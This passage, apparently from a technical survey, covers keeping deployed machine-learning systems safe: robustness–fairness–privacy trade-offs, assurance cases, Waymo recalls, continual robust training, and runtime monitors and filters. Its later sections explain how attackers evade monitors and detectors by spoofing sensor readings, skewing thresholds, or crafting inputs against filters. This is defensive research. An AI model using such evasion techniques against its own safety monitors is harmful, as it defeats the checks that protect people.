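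A failed membership inference attack does not prove that a model protects privacy, because a stronger attack might succeed. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any outcome of training. The usual method, DPSGD, caps the length of each example's gradient at a constant C and then adds random noise.

DPSGD can make a network less robust and less fair. Cresswell reports that shortening gradients and adding noise slow training and leave the network with less smooth decision boundaries, which attackers can exploit more easily. DPSGD can also harm groups with few training examples. Suppose an example from a rare group has a gradient of length 10, because the network does badly on it, and a common example has a gradient of length 1. If the maximum length C is 1, both end up with length 1, so the rare example no longer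 has ten times the influence on what the network learns.

Adversarial training also tends to widen differences in accuracy between classes. Researchers have attributed this to differences in class difficulty, feature distribution and pretraining biases. Average accuracy can hide much of the loss in the worst-affected classes. If adversarial training lowers accuracy from 97% to 94% on one class and from 93% to 76% on another, the average for two equally common classes falls by 10 points, but the gap between them grows from 4 points to 18. Improving fairness can also reduce robustness. According to Cresswell, some fairness methods move training examples closer to the decision boundary on average, so a smaller perturbation can push them across.

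Uncertainty estimates can also be unfair to some groups. If conformal prediction covers a small clinic's images less often than a main hospital's, calibrating separately for the clinic corrects this but enlarges its prediction sets. Cresswell cites experiments in which people made more accurate decisions with smaller sets. Equalizing coverage can therefore make the sets less helpful to doctors at the clinic, who may already have been getting larger ones. The clinic may also have few calibration images, and with only 19, its actual coverage typically differs from a 90% target by about 6.5 percentage points.

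### Testing several concerns on the same system

Separate tests can miss these conflicts, especially if developers train a slightly different network for each test. Spratling therefore proposes a benchmark that applies a single measure to five kinds of image:

- clean images of known classes
- corrupted images of known classes
- attacked images of known classes
- images of classes that were not in the training data
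- unrecognizable images, such as noise or textures, some of them designed to fool the network

A good system accepts the first three kinds and classifies them correctly, and rejects the other two. Common tests of detectors measure only part of this. They often set a different threshold for each collection of unknown images, and some methods also tune other settings separately for each collection. A deployed system has to use one rule for every input, because the source of each image is unknown. The usual detection scores also ignore the labels given to accepted images, so a system could get a perfect score by rejecting every unknown image, accepting all the others and labelling them at random.

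Rejection also affects corruption results. Suppose a system accepts 95% of clean images and 50% of foggy ones, and its network correctly classifies 96% of the accepted clean images and 84% of the accepted foggy ones. Without help, the system then classifies 91% of all clean images correctly, but only 42% of all foggy ones. A corruption test that requires the network to classify every image would not show how many foggy images the system rejects.

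Spratling found that current networks made mistakes on some kinds of image even when trained with methods widely considered the most robust. Earlier studies that Spratling cites found that raising adversarial robustness made networks worse at rejecting unknown classes. Methods that help a network tolerate corruption could have the same effect, because a network that tolerates large changes in appearance may also accept an unfamiliar object that resembles a known one.

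A developer who adds adversarial training in response to a new attack therefore has to repeat the tests for unknown classes too. The results for each kind of image should appear beside any overall score. Scores of 90% on four kinds and 10% on the fifth average 74%, which would hide a nearly complete failure on the fifth. The benchmark also leaves out fairness and privacy, so those need their own tests.

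### Revising an assurance case

Developers can use an assurance case to work out which claims a new concern affects. For example, a factory robot may be designed to stop when a camera detects a worker. A printed jacket pattern that hides the wearer invalidates the assumption that nobody tries to fool the camera. The robot's measured stopping time and the miss rates for workers in ordinary clothes still apply. The factory needs a new claim about patterned clothing and evidence to support it. Until it has that evidence, it could ban such jackets from the hall or stop the robot when people enter.

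Retraining the camera's network puts more of the case in doubt. The stopping time stays the same, but every miss rate now describes the previous network. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, point out that even small changes in the training data can affect a model in ways nobody can predict. Current practice would therefore be to assess the new model from scratch. In AMLAS, their own method for building such cases, that means repeating six stages:

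1. Set the scope of the safety assessment.
2. Derive requirements for the model from those for the whole system.
3. Check the data.
4. Check how the developers trained the model.
5. Verify the trained model.
6. Check how it works once it is part of the system.

Verification alone can take a lot of work. If a claim requires a model to classify 30,000 test images without an error, twelve releases a year require 360,000 image checks for that claim. The developers can reuse the same images instead of collecting and labelling new ones. But if they also use the failures to improve the next release, the images gradually become part of the development data, and results on them no longer measure performance on unfamiliar inputs.

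Skipping the tests can be dangerous, because an update may unintentionally change behaviour. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a feature that stops its cars from blocking school buses and other priority vehicles. The feature was already in earlier software, but it began to fail only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly treated them as blocking a priority vehicle. Good results from school-bus tests on the earlier software would not have applied to the new release.

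Installing a remedy on every affected car does not show that it works. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo said it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents may have had another cause, which NHTSA is also investigating.

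### Proportionate reassessment

Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, which repeats only the parts of the assessment that a change affects. The process has three stages:

1. While building the first assurance case, developers list the assumptions whose failure would invalidate it and set up monitors for them.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developers want to improve the model, people who understand the case decide which claims the change affects and write down their reasons.
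3. If the model needs retraining, the developers choose a method that leaves as much of it unchanged as possible, then repeat the affected parts of AMLAS.

One of their examples is a classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 that encounters a certain class of object once every ten hours of operation. If that accuracy applies to the class, the system misclassifies such an object about once every 77 hours. If the objects become twice as common, the errors occur about once every 38 hours. The accuracy measurement still holds, but the case may not, because it relied on an assumption about how often such objects appear.

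Transfer assurance is inspired by transfer learning, in which developers keep many layers of a network fixed and retrain the rest. Fixed layers preserve only some of the evidence. A detector that measures distances between features from a fixed layer will still give the same scores. But the retrained layers can change any prediction, so developers have to measure accuracy, robust accuracy and calibration again. They are more likely to save work by reusing the claims about scope, requirements and older training data. Transfer assurance is also still a concept, and its second stage relies on the judgement of experts, who could overlook a connection like the one behind the school-bus failures.

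*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), would make the dependencies between components explicit through contracts. A contract for a perception component might list the sensor quality and weather the component needs, and the accuracy and uncertainty information it should provide under those conditions. If a retrained component still meets its contract, the evidence for the rest of the system could remain valid, but only if the contract includes everything the other components rely on. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend versioning the contracts and updating them together with the model, its training data, its operating conditions and the evidence from use.

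### Restricting where the system operates

Developers can also keep the model but stop using it in the conditions that cause trouble. This shrinks D, and the existing evidence still applies to the remaining conditions. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the company restricted operation that day at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. The restriction covered all 3,791 affected vehicles while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

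A restriction needs its own evidence, because it helps only if it reliably keeps the system out of the dangerous conditions. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company then restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

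The problem reappeared in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes eight cases between 1 October and 6 November in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo narrowed the cars' operating conditions on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then barred the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A ban on all freeway driving is much easier to enforce than a ban on entering closed lanes, but it also excludes far more driving that the software might have handled safely.

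### Monitoring and legal duties

Developers can revise an assurance case only if they learn that something has changed. Waymo found the first school-bus incident through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025, and its engineers identified the cause in October while studying an increase in such incidents. The company owns every affected car and knows which software each one runs. A developer whose customers run a model on their own computers may have neither advantage.

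A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses will appear about every ten days in a system with 10,000 uses a day, but only about once every three years in a pilot with 100 uses a day. A pilot that shows no faults is therefore weak evidence that the larger system will be free of rare ones.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides a steady service, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and effects on society at large.

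Rao and colleagues found that methods and even terminology for monitoring deployed systems were still immature. Developers have trouble detecting drift in a system's inputs or behaviour and keeping complete logs when the system runs across many machines. They also share too little information about incidents, so one company may not learn about a failure that another has already investigated. Experts have not settled how often to monitor or how much of the work to automate. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring. The study mainly documents these gaps, with a focus on generative AI, and does not set a standard that a developer could follow.

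The EU AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, including protection against adversarial examples where relevant. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, to check whether they still comply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month. The later date is mainly for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

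The Act also requires a high-risk system to pass a formal assessment before it goes on the market, and again after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Retraining in response to an unforeseen attack would be harder to fit within that exception.

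## Retraining a deployed model against a new attack type

When an attack defeats a deployed network, the network's developer can retrain it on that attack. Attackers can keep using the attack until the new version is ready, so the retraining has to be quick. The new version also has to stay robust to older attacks, but retraining can destroy that robustness.

Most research treats robustness as a game with one round. The developer trains a network, an attacker attacks it, and the developer loses if the error exceeds a set tolerance. Dai, Xiang and colleagues object that this ignores what happens after the attack. They think it unlikely that a single network can resist all present and future attacks, so they argue that every defence should include a way to update the network and that researchers should judge a defence partly by how fast the network recovers. One of their examples is a social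 media site's filter for harmful posts, which will inevitably miss some disguised posts but shouldn't keep missing the same disguise for long.

### Continual adaptive robustness

Dai, Xiang and colleagues call their goal continual adaptive robustness. In the version that Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues later tested, K(t) is the set of attacks that the developer knows about at time t. The set only grows. U(t) is the share of test images that the current network misclassifies under at least one attack in K(t), or 1 minus its union accuracy. The developer has to meet two limits:

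U(t) ≤ δᵤ, if the developer learned of a new attack less than Δt ago

U(t) ≤ δₖ, at all other times, with δₖ smaller than δᵤ

The grace period Δt is the time allowed for an update. The looser tolerance δᵤ applies during this period, so the network needs some robustness to an attack it was not trained on, even before the update.

Two simple strategies each satisfy only part of the definition. Retraining from scratch on all known attacks each time requires a long grace period Δt. A developer could instead rely on one broad defence and never update it, which requires no grace period but means accepting a large δₖ, because such defences are weak against their worst attack.

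The definition has some weaknesses. If the developer learns of new attacks more often than once every Δt, the system is always in a grace period and the stricter tolerance never applies. Attacks that the developer hasn't discovered don't count towards U(t). The original version by Dai, Xiang and colleagues is stricter because it also applies δᵤ to attacks that only the attacker knows, and it limits the error on clean images.

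### When the developer has only attacked examples

Continual adaptive robustness assumes that the developer learns how each attack works, for instance from a research paper or the company's security team. The developer can then run the attack on their labelled training images to make as many examples as they need.

If an attacker finds the weakness first, the developer may have only the altered inputs that reach the system. Dai, Xiang and colleagues call recovery under these conditions adversarial resilience. It is much harder for several reasons:

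- The developer has neither the correct labels nor the original images, and most training losses need at least one of them.
- An attacker who knows that the system learns from its inputs can submit some that damage the next version, which is called poisoning.
- The developer may have only a few examples, while adversarial training usually needs many.
- If the network keeps learning from ordinary inputs while nobody attacks it, it may lose its initial robustness.

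People could label some of the suspicious inputs, or a generative model could estimate the originals. But the generative model and the detector that selects the suspicious inputs would also need to resist attacks. Dai, Xiang and colleagues propose continual adaptive robustness, a simpler problem that avoids most of these difficulties.

### Continual robust training

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues describe their method, continual robust training, as the first defence designed for this simpler problem. It works as follows:

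1. Before deployment, train the network adversarially on the initial attack. The experiments used 100 epochs.
2. When a new attack becomes known, keep the current parameters and fine-tune them for ten epochs at a low learning rate, using attacks chosen from K(t).
3. Deploy the new version, and return to step 2 when the next attack becomes known.

They compare three rules for choosing the attacks in step 2. The simplest uses only the newest attack. MAX fine-tuning uses the most damaging known attack for each image. The third rule, adapted from a 2022 method by Croce and Hein, picks one attack for each batch, with a probability proportional to the network's recent error under it:

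Pr[attack i] = errorᵢ / Σⱼ errorⱼ

If the error rates under three attacks are 30%, 45% and 65%, the program picks those attacks with probabilities of about 0.21, 0.32 and 0.46. This error-weighted rule picks the hardest attacks most often without dropping the others, and it runs only one attack per batch, however many are known.

The regularized version uses adversarial ℓ2 regularization, which penalizes how far an attack can move an image's logits, in both initial training and fine-tuning. To save time, the search for the penalty takes one step, while the search for the attacked training image takes ten.

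### The logit-distance bound

The motivation for the penalty is a bound on how much a network's loss can differ between two attacks. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the largest distances by which the two attacks can move the logits of image x, and let L₁ and L₂ be the network's average losses under them. For n randomly drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ [ d₁(xᵢ) + d₂(xᵢ) ] + M₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

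M₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. The proof uses the triangle inequality. If one attack moves the logits by 1 and the other by 2, the two sets of logits are at most 3 apart, so the losses differ by at most 3M₁. The last term is the sampling error. The same expression also bounds the gap between the loss on clean images and the loss when the attacker can choose either attack.

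The bound is too loose to guarantee much. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, M₁ is about 1.41, so average distances of 1 and 2 allow the losses under the two attacks to differ by more than 4. For comparison, a network that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a loss of only 2.3. The bound also compares two attacks on the same network. Measuring forgetting requires comparing the network before and after an update, which Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge their theory doesn't cover.

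They therefore measured both quantities while fine-tuning an ℓ2-trained network for StAdv over 25 epochs. The gap between clean loss and union loss rose and fell with the logit distances. Regularization kept both the gap and the distances lower, but they still grew during fine-tuning. With regularization, the gap grew because clean loss fell faster than union loss, whereas union loss rose without regularization.

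### Forgetting in the CIFAR-10 sequence

In the main experiment, a developer starts with ℓ2 attacks and then learns about StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor, in that order. The table shows the results of fine-tuning on StAdv alone after learning about StAdv.

| Network | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial network | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| After fine-tuning on StAdv | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% |
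| Initial network, regularized | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% |
| After regularized fine-tuning on StAdv | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% | 70.87% |

Without regularization, fine-tuning fixed most of the weakness to StAdv but lowered accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 24 points. A network trained from scratch on both attacks with MAX did better than the fine-tuned network on both, reaching 58.65% under ℓ2 and 57.21% under StAdv. By that comparison, about 11 of the 24 points reflect a trade-off between resisting the two attacks, and about 13 reflect forgetting.

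With regularization in both stages, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell by less than eight points. Part of the benefit comes from the initial training, since the regularized network already had 48.23% accuracy under StAdv and needed to change less. To isolate the effect of regularizing fine-tuning, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues took networks trained without regularization on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and tried 144 pairs of initial and new attacks. Regularized fine-tuning improved union accuracy for most pairs, by up to 8.66 points, but usually lowered clean accuracy. Penalties based on random noise are useful in initial training, but they lowered union accuracy for many pairs when used in fine-tuning.

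Retraining against StAdv also made the network weaker against ℓ∞ attacks, which the developer didn't yet know about. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 28.41% to 6.09% without regularization and from 34.00% to 21.40% with it. Updating a system against one attack can therefore make it more vulnerable to the next.

The next table gives each method's union accuracy over the attacks known at each point in the sequence, and its total training time, including that of the initial network.

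| Attacks used in fine-tuning | After StAdv | After ℓ∞ | After ReColor | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 41.05% | 7.95% | 2.49% | 16.14 |
| Newest only, regularized | 55.04% | 36.66% | 19.20% | 27.91 |
| Error-weighted | 48.13% | 28.96% | 29.44% | 15.69 |
| Error-weighted, regularized | 55.83% | 35.68% | 34.92% | 26.86 |
| MAX | 51.32% | 35.18% | 36.02% | 26.75 |

Fine-tuning only on the newest attack eventually fails, with or without regularization. By the end of the sequence, the unregularized network's accuracy under StAdv fell back from 54.50% to 3.93%. Methods that kept training on old attacks did much better. Developers can always keep training on old attacks, because they can generate new examples of any attack once they know how it works.

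Some updates are unnecessary. Before the ReColor update, the network with regularized, error-weighted fine-tuning already had 72.16% accuracy under ReColor. The update raised that only to 72.35%, and it lowered accuracy under StAdv from 61.55% to 58.50% and union accuracy over all four attacks from 35.52% to 34.92%. Regularized fine-tuning on ReColor alone cut union accuracy much more, from 36.62% to 19.20%. A developer can avoid such losses by testing the current network on a new attack before retraining.

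The tolerances would also have to be loose to cover this sequence. With regularized, error-weighted fine-tuning, the error after an update rose from 44% with two known attacks to 65% with four, so δₖ would have to be at least 65%. The error was highest when the developer learned about ℓ∞ attacks. The StAdv update had lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ to 15.36%, so δᵤ would have to be about 85%, compared with a 90% error for guessing among ten classes.

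### Updating compared with training from scratch

A developer could instead train a new network on all four attacks at once. The table compares the final networks.

| Training | Clean | Average of four | Union of four | Total hours | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, MAX | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 | 61.09 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 | 13.15 |
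| Fine-tuning, MAX | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.75 | 8.45 |
| Fine-tuning, error-weighted and regularized | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 | 3.35 |

The regularized method has the best clean and average accuracy. Training from scratch with MAX has the best union accuracy, and MAX fine-tuning has slightly higher union accuracy than the regularized method for almost the same total time. So an attacker who can choose among the four attacks would do slightly better against the regularized network than against either MAX network.

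The regularized method's main advantage is that it updates quickly. Only the time after a new attack becomes known counts towards the grace period. Each regularized update took about three hours, while the MAX updates took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours because MAX runs every known attack on every image. The difference would probably grow with more known attacks.

These times are approximate. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues give 17.17 hours for the regularized initial training in one table and 11.15 in another. The lower figure would reduce the method's total to about 21 hours. The times for training from scratch cover training only up to the best version of each network. A developer can't know which version is best without training further, so the real times would be longer.

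Longer fine-tuning narrows the gap in union accuracy. The regularized method reached 36.83% with 25 epochs per update instead of ten, but the last update took 7.78 hours. Another version applies the penalty to late-layer features instead of logits. Its best setting reached 37.15%, almost matching MAX training from scratch, and the last update took 2.91 hours. But its clean accuracy was 83.94%, nearly four points below the logit version's.

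### Other datasets and starting attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and with a second sequence of attacks (ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, then ℓ2). Both sequences contain the same four attacks. The table shows the final union accuracy with ten epochs per update.

| Images and initial attack | Error-weighted | Error-weighted, regularized | MAX fine-tuning | MAX from scratch |
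|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

Regularization helped considerably in two of the six cases, made little difference in three and did harm in one. For the CIFAR-100 network that started from ℓ2, where it did harm, regularization improved accuracy under ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks but lowered it under StAdv from 19.78% to 10.89%. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues suggest that robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve on this dataset, where even clean accuracy was only 60% to 70%. Differences of about a point mean little in any row, because similar differences appear between networks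 trained in the same way. The two CIFAR-100 networks trained from scratch with MAX against the same four attacks differ by 0.4 points, and the corresponding results for random training differ by one point.

Training initially against ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 attacks improved the results of every fine-tuning method on every dataset. On ImageNette, it raised the result of MAX fine-tuning by almost 13 points, more than regularization added anywhere in the table. A likely reason is that ℓ∞ training gave better protection against StAdv from the start. On ImageNette, the ℓ∞-trained network had 61.32% accuracy under StAdv before any update, compared with 10.65% for the ℓ2-trained one. A developer can also choose the initial attack before deployment with little extra effort. But only two initial attacks were tested, so the results don't show how to pick the best one for attacks that are still unknown.

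MAX training from scratch was the best method in five of the six cases, and the margin was wide on ImageNette when the initial attack was ℓ2. A developer could combine the approaches by deploying a fine-tuned network within hours and replacing it once a network trained from scratch is ready. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues did not test this combination and leave open which approach is better in general.

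### Later methods

Fine-tuning on a new attack causes forgetting because it overwrites parameters that robustness to earlier attacks depends on. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) instead combines several specialized parts of a network, called experts, and uses routers to decide how much each contributes. The paper claims the best results to date over several attack sequences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet, with high accuracy on clean images. Attackers could target the routers, so tests of such a defence need attacks that optimize against the routers and experts together.

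In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods often assume plenty of attacked images at every stage, while a real developer may have only a few. Their method trains on a small number of adversarial examples per stage and includes a loss designed for this setting. It is closer to adversarial resilience than continual robust training is, but a developer would still have to recognize the attacked images first.

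Claims about adapting to "new attacks" also need to be checked for how the new attacks differ from the old ones. According to Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, a 2023 continual defence method treated different ways of searching for ℓ∞ changes as separate attacks. These attacks all have the same allowed set S(x), so adapting from one to another is probably easier than adapting from ℓ2 attacks to StAdv.

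### Discovery, testing and scale

The reported hours cover training only. Users remain exposed from the first successful attack until the developer installs the new version, a period that also includes discovering the attack, reproducing it and testing the retrained network. If an attack goes unnoticed for 30 days and testing takes five, retraining in three hours instead of 61 shortens the exposure from about 37.5 days to 35. If a research group publishes the attack before anyone uses it and testing takes one day, the same reduction in training time shortens the exposure from about 3.5 days to little more than one. Fast retraining is therefore most valuable when developers learn about attacks early.

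Continual robust training has no way to discover new attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues say that a developer would need a monitoring system that can detect an unknown attack and reproduce it for training. Their experiments also leave out the work of re-establishing the safety case after each update, and this work can easily take longer than three hours. Frequent small updates could even increase the total work.

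It is also unclear whether these results hold for larger networks. The CIFAR experiments used a network with about 36 million parameters, and the ImageNette experiments used a smaller ResNet-18. Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network has ten times as many parameters as the network in the CIFAR experiments and was trained on 500 million examples. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 cover only 500,000 images, and the experiments don't show whether that is enough to change such a network without damaging its existing robustness. A larger network might also forget less. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues note that resisting more attacks may require more parameters, and suggest adding some during fine-tuning.

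Dai, Xiang and colleagues include jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to produce harmful content) among the attacks that developers should be able to defend against quickly. But the experiments on continual robust training cover only image classifiers, and the gradient search used for its penalty would not cover every rephrasing of a prompt.

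## Monitors, filters and local repairs that avoid retraining

Retraining against a new attack takes hours at best, and testing the new version can take longer. A developer who can't wait can instead change what surrounds the network, or change only a small part of the network itself.

| Option | What it reads | What it changes | New concerns it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor with a fallback | The machine's state, sometimes the network's output | Which controller acts | Failures that show up in the measured state |
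| New abstention threshold | Uncertainty scores on new data | The cut-off | Scores that have drifted on familiar inputs |
| Separately trained filter | Each input | Whether the system accepts it | A recognizable new kind of input |
| Input purification | Each input | The input itself | Small changes made by an attacker |
| Test-time adaptation | Recent inputs without labels | A few of the network's parameters | A new sensor, site or type of weather |
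| Local repair | A list of failures or an unsafe region | A few parameters, or the controller in one region | Failures that someone can describe exactly |

Monitors, thresholds and filters control only whether the system uses the network's answer. The network's answers stay the same, so earlier test results remain useful, but the developer has to measure how many ordinary inputs the system now rejects. Purification and adaptation can change the answer to any input, so the developer has to retest accuracy, robustness and calibration.

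### Runtime monitors and the simplex design

In a simplex design, a neural network normally controls the machine while a simpler fallback controller stands by. The fallback doesn't have to do the network's job, so it can be as simple as braking, but it can keep the machine safe only from certain states, called its recoverable region. A monitor switches control to the fallback when the network's next action would take the machine out of that region. Engineers then have to prove the safety of the monitor and the fallback, but not of the network. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority.

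Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, tested the design on a simulated rover that drives to a target between obstacles. The fallback takes over if the network's next action would leave the rover in a state where

distance to the nearest obstacle < 0.2 m + v²/(2a) + 0.01 m

The first term is a safety distance, the second is the braking distance at speed v and deceleration a, and the third allows for obstacles that stick out between two sensors. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, with a = 1.6 m/s², the limit is 0.41 m. Control returns to the network only at 0.81 m, which prevents constant switching.

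The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and kept control for about 16 seconds per affected run. Phan and colleagues used that time to retrain the network in the background. In separate tests of the network alone, the share of runs that would have triggered a switch to the fallback fell from 10% to 0.8%.

The monitor doesn't need a diagnosis of why the network fails, so this design can handle some unforeseen attacks. But Phan and colleagues assume that the monitor has accurate readings of the machine's full state. If an attacker adds half a metre to every distance reading, a rover 0.4 m from a wall appears to be 0.9 m away, and the monitor does nothing. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on learned controllers in mobile networks, notes that earlier work dealt with monitors whose errors are random and measurable. It examines whether a monitor can evaluate its switching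 condition at all when an adversary corrupts its measurements, a question it describes as apparently new.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the design into a real pendulum and rover. The network runs under Linux, while the monitor and fallback run in a separate virtual machine on the same chip, so an attacker who takes over the Linux side doesn't automatically control them. The fallback also takes over if the network's output arrives too late. Nesti and colleagues report that the design prevented faults caused by the network, but warn that alternating between controllers can itself make a machine unstable. They also stress that developers must measure the delay between the two sides. For a rover like the simulated one, an extra delay of 0.1 seconds at top speed would use up 8 cm of the 20 cm safety distance.

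Some systems have only a weak fallback. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, whose most cautious action is to turn off the insulin pump. Turning it off does not remove insulin already given, so the monitor has to act before the network gives too much.

### False alarms and the fallback

Dangerous inputs are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a system receives one million inputs, 100 of them dangerous, and its monitor detects 95% of dangerous inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

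| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At one minute per alarm, a person would need 168 hours to review them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

The fallback will therefore run mostly on false alarms, so it has to be safe when nothing is wrong. Suppose every undetected dangerous input causes a collision, and the fallback, such as an emergency stop, causes one with probability q each time it runs. There are then 100 collisions without the monitor and 5 + 10,094q with it, so the monitor reduces collisions only if q is below about 0.94%. A fallback that stops a car in a traffic lane might not meet that limit. A gentler response, such as slowing down until a second sensor confirms the danger, does less harm in a false alarm but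 takes longer to deal with a real danger.

Published detection rates can look better than they would in use because networks make many errors on the test sets. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) reran several monitors that predict when a network is wrong. One of them, SelfChecker, compares the activity in a network's layers with that of training images, and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers point to a different class from the final answer. On CIFAR-10, where the network was wrong on about a fifth of the images, SelfChecker flagged 1,251 of 1,955 wrong answers (64%) and 239 of 8,045 correct ones (3%), so 84% of its alarms were right. At the same rates, with 100 errors in a million inputs, it would catch 64 errors and raise about 29,700 false alarms.

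SelfChecker also appeared to use the most computing resources of the three monitors compared. Another monitor, DeepInfer, flagged none of the 147 wrong predictions that one house-price model made on 292 houses. Pinconschi and colleagues add that such monitors mainly suit inputs that resemble the training data, so they are less useful when conditions change.

### New thresholds and added filters

Resetting an abstention threshold is the smallest change a developer can make, and it adds no delay. Suppose a new camera raises every image's uncertainty score, and a threshold that used to reject 5% of familiar images now rejects 30%. The developer can score 200 familiar images from the new camera and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. The true rejection rate will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 5%.

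A new threshold can't change the order of the scores. When Ledda and colleagues attacked one robust network, altered images from unknown classes usually had lower entropy than familiar images. A threshold that rejected most of the altered images would have rejected even more of the familiar ones.

The developer also needs to know that the new images are familiar. If a program sets the threshold so that 95% of recent inputs pass, an attacker can influence the threshold. When 10% of those inputs are malicious and have the highest scores, half of the malicious inputs pass. The developer cannot check the result by measuring accuracy in use, because live inputs have no labels. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Navy framework for tracking activity on ship decks that uses confidence and similarity scores as a substitute. These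 scores were correlated with accuracy in the paper's tests, but an attacker could break that correlation.

The framework also includes a separately trained filter, an autoencoder network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The filter flags an image as unfamiliar if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Goodman and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees, and its rebuilding error grew as test digits were rotated further. A classifier trained on the same range had 100% accuracy at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% at 90 to 120. A filter strict enough to reject everything outside the training range would therefore reject many images that the classifier gets right.

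Instead of retraining the network, a developer could train a filter on examples of a new attack. The filter would add about one more forward pass per input, or less if it is small. But an attacker who knows the filter can use its score to craft inputs that fool both the filter and the network, as Carlini and Wagner did when they bypassed ten detectors in 2017.

### Input purification

Purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which first adds noise to the image x,

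√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

and then removes it in many small steps. The constant a sets the amount of noise. With a = 0.9 and pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the usual attack budget of 8/255 (0.063 on this scale). The noise drowns out the attacker's changes, and the model then rebuilds a plausible image. The method needs no examples of the new attack, which makes it attractive against unforeseen ones.

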